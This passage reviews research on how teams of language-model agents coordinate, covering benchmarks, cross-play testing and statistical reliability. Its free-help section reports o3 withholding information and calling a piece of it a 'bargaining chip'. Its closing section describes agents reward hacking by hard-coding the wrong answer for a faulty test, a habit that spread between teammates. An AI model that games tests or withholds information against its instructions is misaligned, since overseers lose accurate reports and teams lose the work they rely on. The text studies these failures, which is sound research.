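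The researchers also gave a single agent all the data. Bigger teams received bigger problems, so the single agent's input grew too. The table shows success rates for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Team size | Combining results: one agent | Team | Neighbours' data: one agent | Team | Everyone's data: one agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 82% | 90% | 62% | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 77% | 51% | 73% | 22% | 60% | 9% |
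| 50 | 33% | 18% | 30% | 6% | 27% | 0% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 13% | 5% | 10% | 0% |

The single agent struggled as its input grew, but the teams did worse at every size. Even two agents solved only about half as many of the hardest problems as one agent with the same data. DeepSeek's teams solved 36% of those problems with two agents, 6% with 20 and none with 50.

The agents often organised themselves sensibly. When 20 copies of DeepSeek looked for the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to agent 0, which collected the results. Nobody had assigned it that role, but having the lowest ID number may have made it the obvious choice. On the hardest problems, having one agent collect everything made teams less successful, because that agent had too much data to process. Larger teams also communicated less thoroughly. DeepSeek's agents sent each teammate an average of 2.8 messages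 in teams of two, but only 0.14 in teams of 100.

### Missing facts or wrong calculations

Liu and colleagues argue that agents usually exchange enough information but can't turn it into a correct answer. One piece of evidence is that DeepSeek scored 88% on the easiest problems when near misses counted, compared with a success rate of 62%. This is weak support, because an agent that never heard from one of its teammates could also come close to the right answer.

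The researchers used the message logs to classify about 300 runs, of which 153 succeeded. In 112 runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough teammates. One agent in a team of 100 answered after contacting only 28 of the others. In 90 runs, the agents submitted different answers. In 86, an agent received all the data but miscalculated, for example answering 619 instead of 620. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

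The two causes are easier to separate when agents can use a solver, a program that finds the best decision given what the agent believes about the situation. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the solver to some teams but not others. In one task, two agents planned a menu when each knew only some of the ingredients and the guests' preferences. In another, a leader and two workers decided who should do which job. The table shows GPT-5.1's scores as a percentage of the best possible reward.

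| Task | One agent with all the information | Team | Team with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu, preferences given as numbers | 96.7 | 95.6 | 90.3 |
| Menu, preferences described in words | 90.7 | 56.0 | 54.6 |
| Dividing up jobs | 91.7 | 80.3 | 76.1 |

Two agents that had to exchange numbers did almost as well as one agent that had all the information. They did much worse when they had to interpret descriptions in words and pass them on. The solver didn't reduce this loss for GPT-5.1, probably because its agents had misunderstood the situation and the solver worked from their misunderstanding. Calculation was a bigger part of the problem for DeepSeek-V3.2, and the solver raised its score for dividing up jobs from 53 to 81.

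Discussion can also correct mistakes. With the solver, a team of GPT-4.1-mini agents scored 68 on dividing up jobs, while a single agent with all the information scored 45. Each setting had 60 tasks. But Wang and colleagues switched off the models' internal reasoning, and a single agent that checked its own work at length might not have needed the discussion.

Clear individual messages don't guarantee a good result either. In *CRAFT*, by Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026), three agents each see one side of a target structure and tell a fourth how to build it from coloured blocks. A long block can look short from one side. The builder can also place or remove only one block per turn, so it may have to choose between two accurate instructions. Across 15 models, neither stronger reasoning nor better individual messages reliably led to better coordination.

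### Sorting with a shared procedure

Sorting is a simple example of the difficulty, because an ordinary program can do it in a fraction of a second. In *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each agent sees one segment of a list, and the team must sort the whole list. The agents can broadcast, send direct messages or write to a shared store of labelled values. Success fell sharply as teams grew.

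The agents failed to keep the shared record up to date, follow the same conventions or stop at a consistent point. For example, if one agent numbers positions from 0 and another from 1, both can sort their segments correctly and still write two values to the same place.

Yang and colleagues propose CAMOC, a procedure in which agents share information according to the team's needs, exchange facts about the whole problem early, and commit to a result only once, after checking it. In a sorting task, for example, agents could start by sharing how many numbers each holds, so that they could work out how long the final list must be and notice if part of it was missing. CAMOC substantially improved success and efficiency with several models, most of all when agents used the shared store. It also addresses the most common failure in Silo-Bench, submitting too early, because an agent that knows how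 many contributions to expect has a reason to wait.

### Helping when it costs nothing

So far, the agents have had a clear incentive to share what they know. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) examines what happens when an agent neither gains nor loses anything itself by helping a teammate.

Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. The game contains 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with different pieces. Each agent always has two tasks, which require four pieces each. A public directory shows who holds what. Agents can send any number of messages for free, and a sender keeps a copy of whatever it shares. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits and nothing for helping with another agent's task, but the prompt instructs every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue.

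The best plan is for each agent to ask for all its missing pieces, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it can. An agent can ask in one round and submit in the next, so it finishes two tasks every two rounds. Ten agents should complete about 200 tasks (10 × 2 × 10). A program that followed this plan averaged 204, which the researchers call the perfect-play ceiling.

OpenAI's o3 completed 34 tasks, or 17% of the ceiling, while the weaker o3-mini completed 103, or 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79%.

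Withholding even a moderate share of the information can prevent most tasks from being submitted, because an agent needs every piece before it can submit a task. If each of four missing pieces independently arrives with probability 0.6, all four arrive only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). In normal play, o3 answered 60% of requests. Withholding was not its only problem, since it submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it already had all the pieces.

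### Unwilling or unable

To separate the causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system sent all the necessary requests and the agents decided whether to answer them, so a low score would suggest that agents were unwilling to share. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully and the agents only had to ask and submit, so a low score would suggest that they were unable to do their own part. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling.

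| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of inability. Its agents were bad at asking for the information they needed, though they shared readily when the system sent requests automatically. o3 showed the opposite pattern, performing almost perfectly when replies were automatic but gaining nothing from automatic requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini understood the task but withheld information.

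That conclusion is less convincing for o3-mini. In normal play it answered 95% of requests, and automating the requests cut its output by about two thirds. Unwillingness to share doesn't obviously explain such a large drop. The automatic requests went out every round to every agent that held a missing piece, so they may have overwhelmed the model. The share of ready tasks that o3-mini submitted also fell, from 95% to 61%, although submitting a task doesn't depend on willingness to share. GPT-5-mini shows a similar drop, so overload may also explain part of its result.

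The agents also wrote down private thoughts, which strengthen the case against o3. A search for certain phrases found explicit withholding, bargaining or putting the agent's own tasks first in 39% of o3's thoughts, compared with 0.1% of o3-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". In another, it planned to wait for replies before sending anything so that it could "retain what I need". Under the rules, senders keep a copy of what they send, so o3 had no need to wait for that reason. Some of its withholding may therefore have come from treating the game as a market, where giving something away means losing it, rather than from indifference to the team.

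### Instructions, bonuses and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the normal game. The first added instructions to the prompt, telling agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit at once. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece of information it truthfully shared, a tenth of what a task earned. The third hid the other agents' revenue. The table shows the average number of tasks completed in five runs, out of about 204 possible.

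| Model | Normal play | Explicit instructions | Sharing bonus | Hidden scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

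The bonus almost tripled o3's output, which fits the idea that it had lacked an incentive to share. Yadav and colleagues expected instructions to help models that were unable and bonuses to help those that were unwilling, but the results fit this pattern less neatly than they suggest. GPT-5-mini, which they had classed as unwilling, gained more from the instructions. One of the three instructions was to send what others request, so the instructions addressed unwillingness as well as inability.

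Explicit instructions are the easiest remedy to recommend, because they helped every model and don't change the rewards. A bonus for sharing can encourage agents to send information that nobody needs. The game cancelled duplicate transfers, and a real system with such a bonus would need a similar safeguard.

Hiding the scores seemed to help GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini, perhaps by making the game look less like a competition. Claude Sonnet 4 completed fewer tasks with the scores hidden, but its results varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance. This condition also removed public system messages and the agents' record of their own past thoughts, so the effect of hiding the scores alone is unknown.

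With 20 agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 293 tasks, but its share of the ceiling fell from 79% to 73%. Claude Sonnet 4's share fell from 65% to 51%, while o3's stayed close to 17%. Larger groups therefore made cooperation harder for some models that had cooperated well.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between general ability, measured by a public ranking, and performance in the game (r = 0.16). With only eight models, the true relationship could be anything from fairly strongly negative to strongly positive. But the comparison of o3 with o3-mini shows that a more capable model can cooperate less. All eight models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

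### A checklist for failed runs

You can rarely tell from a final score which of these problems a team had. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 14 kinds, based on complete records of agent teams at work. The collection covers 1,642 runs of seven popular systems. Annotators who labelled the same runs agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For each kind of failure, the table gives a question to ask about a failed run and that kind's share of the failures found.

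| Area | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Did an agent ignore the task's requirements? | 11.8% |
| | Did it act outside its role? | 1.5% |
| | Did it repeat steps it had already finished? | 15.7% |
| | Did it lose earlier parts of the conversation? | 2.8% |
| | Did it fail to recognise when to stop? | 12.4% |
| Agents working together | Did the conversation start over for no reason? | 2.2% |
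| | Did an agent guess when it should have asked? | 6.8% |
| | Did the team drift away from the task? | 7.4% |
| | Did an agent keep useful information to itself? | 0.8% |
| | Did it ignore what a teammate told it? | 1.9% |
| | Did its actions contradict its reasoning? | 13.2% |
| Checking the result | Did the team stop too early? | 6.2% |
| | Was a check missing or incomplete? | 8.2% |
| | Did a check approve a wrong result? | 9.1% |

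One run can contain several coordination failures. In one example, an agent withheld the details needed for a login, so the login failed. If the other agent also failed to ask for them, the run would contain two coordination failures. Finding the earliest failure is useful because later ones often follow from it. In Silo-Bench, for example, 67 runs had both early submissions and conflicting answers, and an agent that has already submitted can't help the others agree.

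Knowing why a team of agents failed can help in choosing a fix. If the fault is a missing check, for example, clearer roles are unlikely to help much. Cemri and colleagues changed the design of ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, and its success rate improved by 9.4% with the same model.

The shares of each failure type don't reliably predict what will go wrong in a different system. Withheld information accounts for less than 1% of the failures here, but it may have been o3's main problem in the game of free help. Most of the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied gave agents fixed roles in a joint workflow, where agents have little reason to withhold information.

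*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of forecasting agents that drifted towards the midpoint of their estimates, a failure that matched no single entry on the list. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the list to agents that work for different people and keep private records. One failure it adds is when a team never discovers that a member has an ability the team needs.

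The philosophers' deadlock is also easy to miss with this checklist. Each philosopher picks up a free fork and waits for the second, which looks reasonable in that agent's own record. Someone has to compare all five records to see the mistake, which is that every philosopher reached for the fork on the same side at the same step.

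## Testing how general and how reliable a policy is

Like a deadlock, a policy's weaknesses are easy to miss when the only evidence is one average score from a team of copies. A more informative test takes six steps:

1. State which kind of generality the policy should have: a new team size, layout, partner, task or game.
2. Hold out cases of that kind. A claim about partners needs partners that someone else built, and a claim about games needs a game absent from training, which MARL-GPT never faced.
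3. Fix the scaffold before the first scored game. This includes the prompt, memory, message channels, reasoning effort, model version, scoring rule and response to illegal moves.
4. Run every agent with copies of itself and with every other agent, in every seat.
5. Run reference points on the same cases.
6. Report the number of games, the spread and the worst results alongside each average.

Each reference point helps to rule out a different misreading of the score.

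| Reference point | Misreading it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Random play | The policy is good, when almost any legal actions would score well |
| One agent with all the information | The team coordinates badly, when the task itself is too hard for the model |
| A scripted policy | The task needs a learned policy, when a short program would do as well |
| A trained specialist | The policy is strong everywhere, when it is mediocre everywhere |
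| People | The policy is near the limit of what is possible, when ordinary players do better |

### A small cross-play table

Suppose four developers each build an agent for two-player Hanabi. The table gives invented average scores out of 25, with the first player in the rows and the second in the columns.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 21 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 22 | 23 | 5 | 2 |
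| C | 3 | 4 | 24 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 12 | 21 |

The diagonal, where each agent plays with a copy of itself, averages 23. The other 12 cells average 7.4. A developer who ran only self-play would think all four agents were excellent. Averaging all 16 cells gives 11.3, which still overstates how well the agents play with unfamiliar partners, because a quarter of the cells are self-play.

The individual cells matter too. A and B average 21.5 together, perhaps because both treat a colour clue as a signal to play. A developer who had only these two agents would conclude that playing with an unfamiliar partner causes no problems. C and D score 6 when C starts and 12 when D starts, a difference that a test with only one seating order per pair would miss.

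Filling a full table soon takes many games. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested ten agents from separate training runs in Overcooked, with 500 games per cell, or 50,000 per table. Small networks can play that many, but language models would take too long and cost too much. Larger teams require even more games. Four models can fill the five seats of a Hanabi game in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways, so testers have to choose a sample of teams, preferably before they see any results.

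### How much ten games can show

Suppose a model's ten Hanabi scores average 15, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error is 3/√10, or about 0.95. With ten results, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors, or about 2.1 points, to either side, so the model's true average could plausibly be anywhere from 12.9 to 17.1. Many reported differences between models are much smaller, such as o3's half-point lead over Grok-3-mini in two-player games.

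Comparing two such models adds the uncertainty of both. The interval for the difference is about ±2.8 if they play different deals. Playing the same deals cancels out some of the luck, and shrinks the interval to ±2.1 if their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Ramesh and colleagues gave most of their models the same ten deals, which helps. With different deals, measuring a difference to within half a point would take about 280 games per model.

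Playing more games can't make up for testing too few agents. In the invented table, each agent appears in six of the 12 cross-play cells, so one unusual agent affects half of them, even if each cell averages thousands of games. Testing a claim about a training method therefore requires many separately trained agents.

An average can also be far from the scores of almost all the pairs it includes. In Overcooked's Counter Circuit kitchen, Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents averaged 163 when paired with themselves and 59 when paired with one another, with a standard deviation of 57. Some pairs did about as well as in self-play, many scored low, and some failed completely.

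### One model, two Hanabi scores

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that DeepSeek R1 averaged 6.0 points in two-player Hanabi. Ramesh and colleagues later tested R1 with Watson, their simplest prompt, and it scored 14.2. The first score suggests that R1 can barely cooperate with one partner, while the second places it among the stronger models of its time.

The SPIN-Bench paper doesn't state how many Hanabi games each model played or which deals it used, and Ramesh and colleagues suspect the test is unstable. The other models' averages are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be after five games. R1 averaged 6.0, 16.0, 11.3 and 13.0 with two, three, four and five players. Five whole-number scores can't average 11.3, but three scores totalling 34 can. If R1 also played only three two-player games, it earned 18 points in total, and two early collapses would be enough to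 explain its low average.

The prompt may be part of the explanation, but it is unlikely to be all of it. In the single-deal comparison of prompts, Grok-3-mini scored higher with SPIN-Bench's prompt (14.5) than with Watson (12.2). The handling of illegal moves may also have contributed. SPIN-Bench's general rule allowed ten retries and then imposed an automatic loss, whereas Ramesh and colleagues' approach avoids ending a game that way. DeepSeek's models were among those that sometimes broke the required format. The scoring rule probably isn't responsible, since Ramesh and colleagues report that both studies used partial scoring.

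The discrepancy also affects comparisons between team sizes. R1 appeared to improve by ten points when a third player joined, although a third player usually makes coordination harder. With three games per team size, one or two bad games could easily explain that jump.

### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible conventions

A low cross-play score doesn't necessarily mean agents have incompatible conventions. Gessler and colleagues show this with the Button Game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb on Bob's side. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always name the animal without any agreement between them.

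Ten pairs trained by self-play still failed when the researchers swapped their partners. In each pair, Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his Alice tended to light. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner because he had seen all the bulbs, not because he understood other players better.

Gessler and colleagues argue that the original Overcooked kitchens mostly pose the same problem. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has private information to pass on, and most of the kitchens have only a few good strategies. Yet publicly available agents that had made soup many times failed when people left plates on several counters, an arrangement the agents had not encountered before. They stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

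To test this explanation, the researchers let every pair of agents play and saved every tenth state. Each agent then practised with a copy of itself, starting from randomly chosen saved states. They repeated the process ten times, without increasing the total amount of training. No agent trained with a partner from another run.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with itself | With strangers | Training from saved states: with itself | With strangers |
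|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens already had almost no gap, so they are a poor test of whether a partner is good. In Forced Coordination, practice from the saved states nearly closed the gap. In the other two kitchens, the gap shrank but was still 71 and 44 points, so unfamiliar states may not be the whole problem there. The experiment may also overstate the importance of unfamiliar states, because all ten agents practised from the same collection of states, which could have nudged them towards compatible habits, such as using the same counters.

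This result makes the evidence for CEC, which trains one agent in a huge number of kitchens, harder to interpret. CEC agents encounter many more situations than agents trained in one kitchen, and that experience alone could explain their higher scores with unfamiliar partners in the standard kitchens, even if they understand partners no better.

### OvercookedV2

The redesigned game gives the cooks something to communicate. Each cook sees only the nearby cells, the starting positions can vary, and the game picks a recipe at random. A sign displays the recipe, but only to a cook who is close enough to read it. Gessler and colleagues built three kinds of kitchen around this hidden recipe:

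- In the first, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook, at a cost. This is Cat and Dog stretched over a longer game, with the button in place of removing the wall.
- In the second, there is no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. They can try a signal, see whether it worked and build a convention during play.
- In the third, the cooks get neither a button nor feedback. One has to infer the recipe from the ingredients that the other puts in the pot.

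The table shows the agent's average scores in the simpler version of each kitchen, first when paired with a copy of itself and then with unfamiliar partners. Scores can be negative because mistakes subtract points.

| Training | Recipe button | Delivery feedback | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play from saved states | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
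| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Familiarity with more states is no longer enough in the first two kitchens. In the demonstration kitchen, it still raises the score with strangers from 36 to 112, so that kitchen partly tests the same thing as the original game. In a larger demonstration kitchen, it raises the score only from 40 to 60.

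Fictitious co-play has the smallest gap between the two scores in every column, but mainly because its agents do poorly even with copies of themselves. A small gap therefore doesn't mean that agents coordinate well, so a test should report both scores. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population of training partners, and fictitious co-play might do better with a larger one.

### Games the model may already know

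A network trained from scratch learns only from its training games, whereas a language model's training text may include a game's rules, strategy guides and discussions of past games. New deals prevent a language model from recalling a recorded Hanabi game, so Ramesh and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model separate deals. But a model can still use general advice, such as giving clues about 1s early.

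Tessera and colleagues reduce this problem in ALEM by changing the coordination requirements in every episode, so a model can't memorise which targets require help. They also removed rules from the prompt to check how much a model already knew. Given only the available actions and the names of the achievements, Gemma 4 31B earned 7.1% of the reward for base tasks and 1.8% of the reward for coordination.

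Some of that 7.1% may come from prior knowledge of Craftax, the game that ALEM builds on, and some from guesses based on names such as "Make Wood Pickaxe". Adding the Craftax rules raised the base score to 10.1%, so Gemma either hadn't known all of them or hadn't applied them unprompted. The Craftax rules didn't improve coordination, and Gemma needed ALEM's own rules and cues for that.

Another check would be to change the surface details of a familiar game. In a reversed Hanabi, each colour could have three 5s and a single 1, with stacks that run from 5 down to 1. The game would be mathematically identical, so a player who reasons from the rules should score about the same, while one who repeats standard advice would give clues about the wrong cards. An unchanged score would be good evidence against memorisation, but a drop wouldn't prove it, because counting down may be harder for the model.

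### Rare failures and model updates

In Brittle Bridge, a collapse loses the pair 1,000 points, and a typical successful game ends at around −13. Suppose a pair collapses the bridge in 1% of games. About 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), ten test games would include no collapse and would average around −13, although the long-run average is about −23. As a rule of thumb, if n games contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 games without a failure.

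A rare failure can distort the average of a small sample. Grok-3-mini averaged 12.2 over ten games with the Watson prompt, but one game ended early with 3 points and the other nine averaged 13.2. Ramesh and colleagues also report interquartile means, which drop the highest and lowest quarters of the results. These are a steadier measure of typical play, but they leave out the rare failure. If such failures do serious harm, a test should report how often they happen separately.

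Test results can also go out of date. In Hayler and colleagues' tests of Cat and Dog, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, removed it at most 11% of the time. Suppose a cautious Bob takes the certain 0.5 points whenever he sees only a light. With GPT-5.2 as Alice, the pair would average about 3.9 points (0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0.5). With GPT-5.6 Sol, they would average at most about 1.0, even though Bob's policy is the same.

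This comparison covers two models in one small game, so it doesn't show how often updates disrupt working teams. But it gives developers a reason to record exact model versions and to rerun an agent's row and column of the cross-play table after each update. Testing the updated agent only with a copy of itself could miss such disruptions.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent that behaves well alone may also pick up bad habits from its teammates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one visible test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to particular tests and told agents to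 stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents that cheated made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of the increase in cheating over working alone came from the team prompt rather than the teammate's example. The prompt stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A later experiment isolates the effect of the example better because it varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

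| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. By the 3/n rule, its true rate of cheating in this situation could be as high as about 3.6%, still far below the other models' rates.

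The word "accepted" seems to have worked as permission, and the example also showed agents a method that passed when honest code could not. Both explanations fit the results. When the record also noted that auditors had later overturned the acceptance, 68% of agents copied the cheat, down from 96% without that note. In another experiment, catching cheats was not enough to stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too.

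Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record marked nothing as accepted. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The neighbours' influence may not explain all of that difference, since agents and their neighbours would both cheat more on a problem that is easy to cheat on.

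Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest agent warned the team in its chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had left the cheat unlabelled, but 82% cheated if the record had already marked it as accepted. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% when honest agents gave warnings and 30% when they stayed silent.

The habit persisted mainly within a conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

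These experiments show that a team can behave much worse than its members when tested alone, but they don't show how often this happens in deployed systems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that no honest program could pass. Testers could similarly plant a teammate's bad work in a team's shared record and vary its label. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop agents from copying it.
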